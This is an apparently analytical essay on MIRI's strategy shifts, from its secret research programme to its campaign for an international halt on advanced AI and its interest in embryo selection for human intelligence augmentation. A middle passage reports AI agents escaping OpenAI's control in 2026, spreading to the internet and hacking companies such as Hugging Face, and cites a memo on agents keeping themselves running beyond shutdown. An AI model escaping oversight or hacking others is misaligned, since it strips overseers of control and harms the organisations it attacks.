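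Outside opinion of agent foundations was therefore improving just as MIRI moved much of its effort elsewhere. MIRI had announced the move that spring, before the larger grant came in October, so pressure from this funder is a poor explanation for the change.

### Why MIRI opened new directions in 2017

The first reason MIRI gave for its 2017 strategy update was that senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence might arrive sooner. They pointed to growing investment and to the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. AlphaGo impressed them because it needed no great new idea. Known techniques and a lot of computing power had taken it, within months, from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best.

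MIRI's researchers still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build such AI by 2035, but on average they thought an earlier date moderately more likely than they had a year or two before. That shift made slow research less attractive and made the first such systems more likely to resemble existing machine learning.

The second point seems to favour research on machine learning. MIRI announced such an agenda in 2016 but cut it back in 2017, saying that it had found the agenda "less obviously tractable" than its other research and that the researchers working on it had moved to other projects. Its new programme looked for an alternative to machine learning's usual foundations.

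MIRI (2017) explained its reasoning in its fundraiser, working backwards from a good long-term future to what someone would have to do now. It thought the most likely route was a careful project that used AI of limited ability to end the period of greatest danger. The project's developers would need to understand in detail which problems each part of their system was solving. MIRI did not expect most kinds of AI to allow this unless developers spent years on it afterwards, so someone had to find a more suitable kind early. If this was right, shorter timelines made the search for better foundations more urgent but also less likely to succeed, because any replacement for deep learning would have to catch up with a field that was moving quickly.

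Timelines only partly explained MIRI's new research directions. According to its 2018 update, Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the new work about three years earlier, before the change in forecasts, and Yudkowsky and Soares had contributed distinct ideas. The institute also had the resources to pursue more than one approach, which it had wanted to do since 2015. The new research could employ more people because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare type of mathematician.

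The update listed three themes. The most ambitious was to replace gradient descent with something just as widely applicable. The second was to find parts of thinking that people could understand clearly as thinking, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The third was to experiment on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously tried out in software. One question the programme hoped to answer was whether there is a watertight way to limit how much optimization, the search for whatever best meets some goal, happens inside an optimizer.

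In late 2017 MIRI warned donors that most of what it tried wouldn't work. A year later its leaders sounded more confident, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some hoped it would eventually open a way to attack every basic problem of alignment. They also admitted that their sense of progress rested mostly on abstract arguments and that demonstrations supported it only weakly.

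### The decision to keep results private

From early 2017 MIRI increasingly withheld its results, and in 2018 it explained that most new research would stay private unless someone made a specific case for releasing it. The best-known reason was fear of speeding up AI. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether a successful theory of alignment would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes computation more trustworthy but no faster, while probability theory became central to the discovery of machine learning.

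Secrecy also appealed for practical reasons. Researchers reported that they avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, because they would first have to consider whether each idea was dangerous, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats. MIRI also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas that took a long time to write up. A reader replying to *On MIRI's new research directions*, a forum post that announced the update, found the policy "quite sensible" because it would help concentration.

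MIRI expected the policy to limit outside criticism and ideas, make new recruits harder to find and assess, and make it difficult for donors to judge whether the work deserved support. Staff could say little about the work even when invited to answer questions. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described it as "thinking about various kinds of math" and implementing things. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2019, two years into the programme, its view of the basic arguments for and against had changed little.

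### The December 2020 verdict

MIRI first publicly signaled trouble with the new research at the end of 2019, when it described "steady progress" but said it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in an update from MIRI (2020), Soares announced that the attempt to find new foundations had largely failed.

Soares was unsure why MIRI's programme had not succeeded. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be very hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Each explanation would affect a ranking of bets differently. Bad execution would be little evidence against the approach, and another team might still succeed with it. If the problem was very hard, anyone looking for an alternative to deep learning would probably run out of time, which would be a reason to seek more time. A flawed theory would cast more doubt on MIRI's other research, because Soares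 had described the programme as an extension of the thinking behind agent foundations.

The decision to stop didn't depend on knowing the cause. Soares said that hope faded partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how difficult alignment looked and how soon advanced AI might come. Slow progress alone can greatly reduce a programme's chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme has a 40% chance of working if it gets 15 years, and a 50% chance of getting them, for an overall chance of 20%. After a slow start, its leaders decide that it needs 30 years and see only a 20% chance of having that long. The overall chance is now 8%, although nobody has found a mistake in the theory. Soares and several colleagues kept some hope in the theory, and some staff went on trying to rescue the project.

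In the announcement, MIRI did not specifically lower its ranking of agent foundations, and it still spoke well of its newest theoretical work. Its leaders said that after the failure they remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals they had seen, and that their next projects would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere.

In 2018, MIRI's leaders thought that mainstream methods would fail and that they had a promising alternative. By the end of 2020 they no longer had that alternative, and they thought as little of the mainstream methods as before. This was consistent, since one approach can fail without making its rivals any better, but it left MIRI in a much bleaker position. Its leaders were considering plans that included housing a variety of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying parts of the old theory forward. These were all research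 plans, and MIRI turned to policy only later.

### How well evidence explains the change

The order of events is consistent with MIRI's leaders responding to evidence. They first expressed high hopes, then disappointment with the results, then a loss of hope, and only then reassigned staff. Soares and Yudkowsky, who gave up on the programme as their main effort, were two of the three people whose ideas had started it. They had good reason to prefer a more favourable account of it, because they had asked engineers to join and donors to fund work that nobody else could see. A shortage of money is an unlikely cause, since MIRI had received enough in 2020 to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

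The working conditions of 2020 may have affected the timing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers lived and worked together in rural areas, and MIRI said this had shortened their feedback cycles and led them to change direction more often. It described leaving the 2017 programme as the biggest such change. The published record doesn't show whether talking to each other all day helped the researchers notice a failing project sooner or led them to give up on one that deserved more time.

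The secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Outsiders can't examine the algorithms, see how far the experiments got or judge which of Soares's three causes was the real one. A researcher with a similar idea can't find out whether MIRI already tried it. Still, MIRI gained little by admitting failure, so the admission is more believable than a claim of success would have been. It is evidence that the programme produced less than its leaders had hoped, but much weaker evidence that nobody could find better foundations than deep learning.

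Duncan Sabien defended the research push of 2020 and 2021 as an ambitious project for a speculative idea that could have been amazing. This defence is hard to assess for the same reason. Those dates overlap only with the end of the 2017 programme, so Sabien may have meant its last stage or a later attempt. Either way, an outsider would need to know what the idea was and why it had seemed likely enough to work before agreeing that the bet was good.

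One reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser accepted that secrecy might suit an institute that depends on a few large private donors, but thought it a poor way to raise money from the public. Even if MIRI had to hide some projects, the reader argued, it could say roughly what kind of project each one was, how many hours people had spent on it and whether it was still going. Sabien replied that MIRI published no full list of its projects and their costs because it wanted the freedom to try many unlikely things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. He agreed that donors who wanted to measure what their money bought should give MIRI less of it.

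## What MIRI's strategy statements say about the turn to a halt

MIRI began 2021 without a plan its leaders believed in, and by the end of 2023 its first choice was an international halt. It published its reasons only in January 2024, but its leaders had written about humanity's prospects before they made the decision.

### Two years without a plan

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI's staff looked for better plans and talked with other people working on extinction risk. They kept agent foundations and parts of the 2017 programme going on a small scale, and helped set up a shared office for groups such as Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. In a later update, MIRI (2024) says it first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began turning to public warnings in 2023.

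In 2021 MIRI's leaders thought less of research than before, but they ranked no other option above it, so disappointment with research alone doesn't explain MIRI's later preference for politics. Late that year Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He suggested preparing for a miracle, by which he meant a development that would prove part of his picture of the world wrong.

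Yudkowsky gave his reasons for despair in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of arguments that humanity would not survive advanced AI on its current path. One, which MIRI still makes, is that developers have to succeed on the first dangerous try. He also expected little warning, because he saw no reason for AI to stay near human level while people studied it. He cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that surpassed everything humans knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself.

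He also said that people could not simply decide not to build such a system, because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Several other developers would be able to build something lethal within a couple of years of the leading one. If all the major developers held back, they would only delay the disaster, unless hardware and software progress both halted worldwide.

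MIRI now campaigns for almost exactly that exception. Between 2022 and 2023, MIRI revised its estimate of whether governments might agree to a halt, while Yudkowsky's view of what a halt would have to include hardly changed.

### Why MIRI turned to governments

In the 2024 update, MIRI says that until recently it had "much more hope" in a solution that relied on alignment research. MIRI had long believed that someone would have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. It had expected the careful project described in its 2017 plan to do this with an aligned AI, because the obstacles to a treaty seemed obvious.

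MIRI then lost more hope in the technical route. It thought researchers had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most were working on side issues or assuming the main difficulties away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, also impressed some staff more than they had expected. Those staff already thought advanced AI might come soon, and they concluded from the new models that developers might need few or no further algorithmic advances to build something capable of destroying the world.

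This also made a treaty less likely, since diplomacy is slow. But it still favoured a halt over research, because a halt would provide more time if governments agreed to it soon enough, while researchers would have to finish their work in the time left.

In the fall 2023 staff poll, the median answer was nine years to artificial general intelligence and the mean was 14.6 years. Most answers were under ten years, but a single answer of 52 years pulled up the mean. In 2017, MIRI's researchers saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build such AI by 2035. By 2023, most of the staff polled expected it before then, though the two groups were only partly the same people.

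The forecast of nine years was so discouraging because of how much work MIRI thought remained. In a written statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Bourgon said that alignment was probably solvable in principle, but that the effort might take generations. Nine years is not obviously too short for research in general, and the 2017 programme had run for less than half as long.

MIRI became more hopeful about governments during the same year. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and in March he wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. Both were better received than MIRI had expected. Harlan Stewart, who writes the institute's newsletter, reports that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. Geoffrey Hinton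 and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, then spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Stewart lists Bourgon among sixteen people invited to the Senate forum. The majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking each of them for their p(doom). At the beginning of the year, MIRI would not have predicted that much interest.

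All this is good evidence that people would listen, but weaker evidence that governments would act. People can visit a web page out of curiosity, and the executives who signed the extinction statement went on building more capable AI. Much of this could easily have happened even if a halt were politically impossible. MIRI did not claim much more than the evidence supported. It thought the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier, and it put policy first only because every other plan seemed even less likely to succeed.

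The sources differ slightly on the order of events. The 2024 update gives the reception of the Bankless interview and the TIME article as a reason for the new strategy, while Stewart's newsletter describes the article as the beginning of that strategy. Both can be true if Yudkowsky's first appearances were a small trial whose result persuaded MIRI to commit more effort. The trial would have been more informative if someone had written down beforehand what reception they expected.

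Another pessimist describes a similar change of mind in *Today might be my last birthday*. The writer had ignored governments, believing they could not be sane enough to intervene, but now thinks some officials will listen to scientists. The writer's reasons include the extinction statement, Hinton's Nobel Prize and prominent endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This makes it less likely that only MIRI's staff came to the new view, but the writer's judgement is not independent of MIRI's, since the book is MIRI's own work.

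### What MIRI asks governments to do

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI's plan for persuading governments to agree to a halt, has three audiences, which are politicians, their advisers and the general public. Some politicians can't judge the arguments themselves, so MIRI has to reach the people who advise them, especially those with a background in national security. It has to reach the public because elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI does not expect to convince a large majority of officially recognised AI experts, and doesn't think it needs to.

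In 2025, MIRI's governance team made the fallback of an "off switch" the centre of its research agenda, according to MIRI's own timeline. Governments might build the switch but wait too long to use it. In a memo from autumn 2026, MIRI argues that AI agents will probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, and that nobody could then simply shut them down.

In the draft agreement that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025, Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the full halt, because most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries and other states would find it hard to resist them both. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within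 a couple of years.

The rules for training depend on the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring needed |

OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the maximum these limits allow. Developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

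Governments would enforce the limits by controlling the chips. Advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would use sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers to look for existing chips, and officials would track each new chip from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

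An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so sixteen of them would take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and roughly two years to reach 10²⁴. A group that stayed just under the chip limit could therefore complete a run that needed approval without being caught, but it would struggle to complete a prohibited one without linking several hidden sites.

Limits on computing are not enough if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about a year and a half, developers could match gpt-oss-120B without exceeding the limit. After ten years, a single H100 could achieve in about five hours a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which might be impossible and which Scher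 and colleagues consider wrong in any case.

The draft therefore also prohibits research that would lead toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also make sure developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

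Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. If one of them worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then take further steps to disrupt the project. The restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Signs that this had happened might include years of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work, and a single internationally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously.

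Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps to build trust. They also admit that the design depends on advanced AI continuing to need a lot of computing power. They believed the agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but warned that this might change. If a developer had already trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran that system as well as what they trained next, which would require far more intrusive inspections.

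### How the bet has looked since 2023

Public interest did not rise steadily after 2023, and the mood of that year did not lead directly to a treaty. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, says that more than 30,000 people had signed a letter demanding a pause on AI development, but that people then began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world.

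Interest recovered in late 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, though journalists disagreed sharply about it. That December, MIRI (2025) reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the year and that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI added that it "remains to be seen" how far this will lead to action. A month later, Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress.

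MIRI has an obvious interest in reporting such reactions, so a public statement from the same autumn is better evidence. It asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had organised the extinction statement of 2023, described the signatories in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. The 2025 statement asked for more than the 2023 one, since a person could agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority and still oppose a ban.

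The next change came from AI systems themselves. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien reviewed the year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), published on the book's first anniversary. They describe how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests.

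MIRI argued in its 2024 update that policy work could be valuable even if governments ignored it at first, because they could build on it after a major AI disaster that people survived. The incidents of 2026 were serious enough to test this idea in a small way, and the reaction was at least partly what MIRI had hoped for. In late July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune explains that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies would need a neutral, government-backed way to check that everyone had slowed down together.

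The letter supports MIRI's fallback better than its first choice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but pointed out how carefully the signatories had limited their request. They asked for preparations that would make a later intervention possible, without asking for the intervention itself. They wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown, and did not spell out the full danger. Their request resembles a call for an off switch, which an employee could sign while hoping that nobody would ever use the switch.

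People inside the companies became more outspoken in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that racing ahead "at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In November Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He had been one of the more optimistic advisers in Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

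These developments make a halt look more achievable, but MIRI's own campaign explains only part of them. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, one reader writes that Yudkowsky's 2022 list was frightening but never felt real, that the 2025 book was "distinctly" underwhelming, and that the incidents of 2026 finally made the danger feel real. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given Coxon's warning many times before. If people change their minds mostly because of events, a halt may deserve its high rank, but an extra dollar for MIRI's publicity may achieve less than the institute hopes. MIRI's earlier work could still matter if officials who become alarmed need a detailed plan.

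The evidence from governments is more mixed. By November 2026, a bill to ban superintelligence was before the US Senate. Proposing a ban is politically riskier for a legislator than having a friendly meeting with MIRI, so the bill is some of the best support for the 2023 update. But proposing a ban is much easier than passing one, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a ban in the United States alone would gain only about six months.

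Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that President Trump had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". MIRI's plan needs American leadership, so Trump's position is a serious obstacle unless he changes it or leaves office.

China's position may be less of an obstacle than Americans often assume. A MIRI memo, last updated in October 2026, collects statements going back to 2017 by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in favour of international cooperation on AI. Such statements are easy to make, however, and a government can support cooperation in general without agreeing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

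Some American strategists have moved closer to the idea of an off switch. In 2026 the research organisation RAND published a strategy for superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as keeping every option open. It includes emergency plans and technology for verifying possible agreements. RAND also wants to secure an American advantage, which MIRI would have to persuade the country to give up.

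The bet also has less time than it did. The median forecast in MIRI's 2023 poll was about 2032. Two years later, in *The Problem*, its staff were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. By November 2026, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) put the median date for superintelligence, if nobody intervened, at perhaps early 2028. Jurkovic relied mainly on a report about how far Anthropic had automated its research, written by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Scher and colleagues had warned that this kind of progress would make their draft inadequate.

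Jurkovic agrees with MIRI that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, but ranks the ways of getting one differently. He recommends persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement, or lobbying California. He would lobby Congress or the president only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. He favors faster routes because he thinks most non-technical safety work will not produce results within the six to twelve months that may matter. A voluntary pause would not bind companies that refused to join, so on MIRI's view it could only be a first step.

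MIRI's leaders remain pessimistic. In October 2026, Soares put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at above 50%, and he had not added to a retirement account in a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). On the whole, events since 2023 support MIRI's judgement that the public, scientists and some politicians would listen, but they give much less support to the idea that governments will agree to a halt in time.

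### Objections to the turn

When MIRI announced the new strategy, some readers doubted that staff hired for technical work would succeed in politics. Thiergart dissented because of a similar worry.

When donors raised the question in 2025, Sabien replied that the book and its publicity were also unlike anything MIRI had tried before, so their success showed that it could do well outside its usual work. This is a fair answer to doubts about whether MIRI can attract attention, but it is weaker evidence that MIRI can help bring about a treaty. The governance team's technical work, which uses skills MIRI already had, is better evidence of that. In late 2025, Scher was invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how countries could verify an agreement on AI.

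MIRI also had reason to enter politics in 2023 despite its inexperience, since few others were willing to ask for a complete halt. That reason is weaker now. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in TIME that September by Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, makes a demand very close to MIRI's. It urges governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning. As more experienced campaigners take up the cause, MIRI probably adds most by working out the details of an agreement.

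Other critics worried about the effect on research. One predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. The reader of the 2024 update who wanted more people with their own angle on alignment thought MIRI considered further work hopeless only because it was too attached to its own framing of the problem.

MIRI replies that a halt would give researchers the time they lack, and says that it still supports some alignment research. This answers the charge that MIRI opposes such work, but not the concern that its campaign might fail. If talented people leave research and governments still do nothing, the world is worse off than if those people had stayed. How serious this is depends on how many people MIRI influences, which nobody seems to have measured. Jurkovic wants most non-technical people to work towards a pause, but also wants some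 researchers to stay on alignment in case there is no pause.

AI companies hope instead that AI systems will soon do the alignment research themselves, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be unable to solve such hard problems quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Developers would also need either to align the systems doing the research first or to get honest work out of unaligned ones. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

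*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the book, that no evidence could count against MIRI's predictions. If an AI behaves badly, a pessimist can call it an early sign of disaster, and if it behaves well, the pessimist can say it isn't yet powerful enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's record adds to the suspicion. One commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* pointed out that he had expected a small group to write a program that would then improve itself, a "brain in a box in a basement". He had also mocked neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. He was wrong about these things, and MIRI's current plan depends on that, because no government could enforce the draft agreement if a few people in a basement could build superintelligence without special chips.

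Defenders reply that someone can be bad at predicting the path to advanced AI and still be right about where it leads, just as scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. The comparison helps their case only if the long-term forecast has support of its own. Climate scientists can test their models against past climates, but there are no past superintelligences to test a theory against.

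MIRI holds that this is why developers can't rely on trial and error. In a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a critic accepted that AI too weak to kill people differs from AI that could, but asked why the difference should matter so much, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic thought MIRI would have to show that alignment methods are likely to fail when an AI becomes able to take over, and that its general arguments didn't show this.

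Parts of MIRI's case can be tested against evidence. Its staff expect training to produce AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the incidents of 2026 fit that expectation. Years of increasingly capable agents without such incidents would have counted against it. But many people who are much less pessimistic also expected some misbehaviour, so the incidents are weak evidence that MIRI is right about the final outcome.

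Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries to prevent much smaller risks. This argument doesn't rely on MIRI's certainty, so a reader can reject the book's confident title and still support the treaty. However, someone who puts the risk at 10% has to take the alternatives more seriously. These include a shorter pause, which Scher and colleagues concede might reduce the danger substantially, and continued alignment research under stricter rules.

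## What biology and forecasts say about human intelligence augmentation

A halt would give people more time to work on alignment, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that researchers no more capable than today's would solve it even with that time. They want to use the time to produce smarter researchers. Yudkowsky considered the same idea in 2008 and decided against working on it. His reasons help explain why it later rose in his ranking.

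### How the bet moved

Yudkowsky compared AI with human enhancement in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He had chosen AI mainly because he didn't expect anyone to find a way to make people smarter than the smartest existing humans in time to matter. He thought work on biology would be slow, regulators might refuse to approve the experiments, and even geniuses would need years to learn their subject.

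He was especially doubtful about uploading. Scanning a brain, running the copy and improving it would take far more computing power, and probably much better cognitive science, than building an AI. He compared the project to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747, which would be harder than building the aircraft. The brain had also evolved to work within narrow limits, so a large change might drive a person insane.

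Some people suggested leaving alignment to augmented humans, who they thought would do it better. Yudkowsky rejected this because the plan would fail catastrophically if AI came first. He thought halting a dangerous technology usually required everyone to cooperate, which he considered impossible, so nobody could delay AI until augmentation worked. But he was not very confident that AI was the easier or safer route, and said he might change jobs if someone found a good enough way to augment people.

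Others at MIRI were interested in the biology. Carl Shulman described a technique called iterated embryo selection in 2009, according to the reference page *Iterated embryo selection*, and later analysed it as a MIRI research fellow with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI's *New Paper*, a 2013 post announcing their work, described the technique as strategically important for Friendly AI. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years. They thought much larger changes would become possible if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells.

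Augmentation became more prominent in Yudkowsky's public statements in March 2023. In his TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology from the halt, unless this complicated the halt at all. In an interview recorded the next day, he said that the exemption was meant to help with human enhancement, and that a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on making people smarter.

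He did not expect this to happen. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered humans and called enhancement "one Hail Mary pass" among several. The others included using brain scanners to train people out of rationalising and releasing a billion well-behaved chatbots on Twitter to spread sanity.

Yudkowsky later summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment", and contrasted it with backing off to look for a clever theory. In its 2024 update, MIRI reported that he and Soares preferred to leave alignment to enhanced people, and gave uploading as an example of enhancement. MIRI added that its staff varied in how hopeful they were about this.

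In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call augmentation the most promising of many ways to use a halt in AI development, and recommend investing in several of them. They also consider it "very uncertain" that the plan would work, and admit that they are not experts in the biotechnology. On another page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they invite scientists, funders and policymakers to get in touch, and offer to introduce them to each other.

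That page lists articles on genetic engineering and brain interfaces but none on uploading, which was the example in 2024. The omission may mean that Yudkowsky and Soares now prefer biological methods, but a page for biotech researchers would probably leave out uploading anyway.

### What embryo selection can achieve

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then use the embryo with the best score. Compared with choosing an embryo at random, the average benefit is:

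gain = expected maximum of n draws × spread among siblings × predictor accuracy

The expected maximum is how many standard deviations above the average the best of n random draws from a bell curve will typically be. For ten draws it is 1.54. The spread is the standard deviation of the genetic part of IQ among full siblings, which Shulman and Bostrom took to be 7.5 points. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the real genetic differences among those siblings.

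With a perfect predictor, choosing the best of ten embryos adds 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom's table gives the same figure, and the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes a gain of that size as the difference between a clerical and a professional job. At an accuracy of 0.4, the gain is only 4.6 points.

Having more embryos to choose from adds surprisingly little. Even with perfect prediction, choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 would raise the gain from 11.5 IQ points to 24.3, because the best of 1,000 is typically just 3.24 standard deviations above average.

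The spread depends on how much of the variance in IQ the score could ever explain. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population, and siblings have about half as much genetic variance among them as that population does. If readable genetic variants explain a share h of the variance in IQ, the spread among siblings is 15 × √(h/2).

| Share of IQ variance that the score could explain | Spread among siblings | Most that the best of ten could gain |
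|---|---|---|
| 50% (matches Shulman and Bostrom's spread) | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |
| 33% (Branwen) | 6.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 14% (Gusev) | 4.0 points | 6.1 points |

The middle row uses an estimate from Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2017), a cost-benefit analysis. Branwen calculated that selecting among ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 would gain about 3 points, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.26 in the formula above. With 2019 predictors and a typical number of embryos, the expected gain was about 2.5 points.

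Patients can expect a smaller gain than this, because IVF often yields only about five embryos and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Branwen allowed for these losses in two groups of real patients, the gains fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points.

A polygenic score can also look more accurate than it is. Parents who pass on variants linked to educational success are often well educated and encourage their children to study, so a score developed on unrelated people partly measures the homes they grew up in. That part of the score doesn't help a couple choose between embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. Companies that sell embryo selection therefore have to check their scores on pairs of siblings, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains.

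The last row of the table allows for this. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev simulated families choosing among ten embryos, using a within-family heritability estimate of 14%. If that figure holds for IQ, even perfect prediction of those genetic effects would add only about 6 points. An accuracy of 0.4 on Shulman and Bostrom's scale would be three quarters of the way to this limit.

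None of this would produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, who are "one or two steps" beyond Einstein. It could make brilliant people more common, but only if a great many parents took part. If every child in a generation were the best of ten embryos, people with IQs above 160 would become about three times as common at a prediction accuracy of 0.4, and six or seven times as common with perfect prediction. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF.

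Iterated embryo selection could go much further. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process without a child being born between rounds. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round could take six months or less. If every round added 4.6 points, 13 rounds would add 60 points in about six and a half years, but the gain per round would shrink as the process used up the available genetic variation.

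The main obstacle to iterated selection is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, though scientists have done the equivalent in mice. Branwen thought the technique was more than ten years away, possibly decades, and that the first optimised embryos might cost $1 million to $100 million. The process would also need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people who raised them.

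Researchers build polygenic scores from data on ordinary people, and hardly anyone alive has a genome like the ones iterated selection would create. A score that works well for IQs between 80 and 140 might therefore not work at 200.

### Editing, brain interfaces and emulation

Germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that make eggs and sperm, so that every cell in the resulting child carries the change. It doesn't require large numbers of embryos and could add variants that neither parent has. But it works only on variants that help cause high intelligence, and scientists mostly don't know which those are, whereas selection can also use variants that merely tend to accompany it. Each edit would also add very little and might damage the cell, so a large gain would take many accurate edits at once, and only a few were possible when Branwen wrote.

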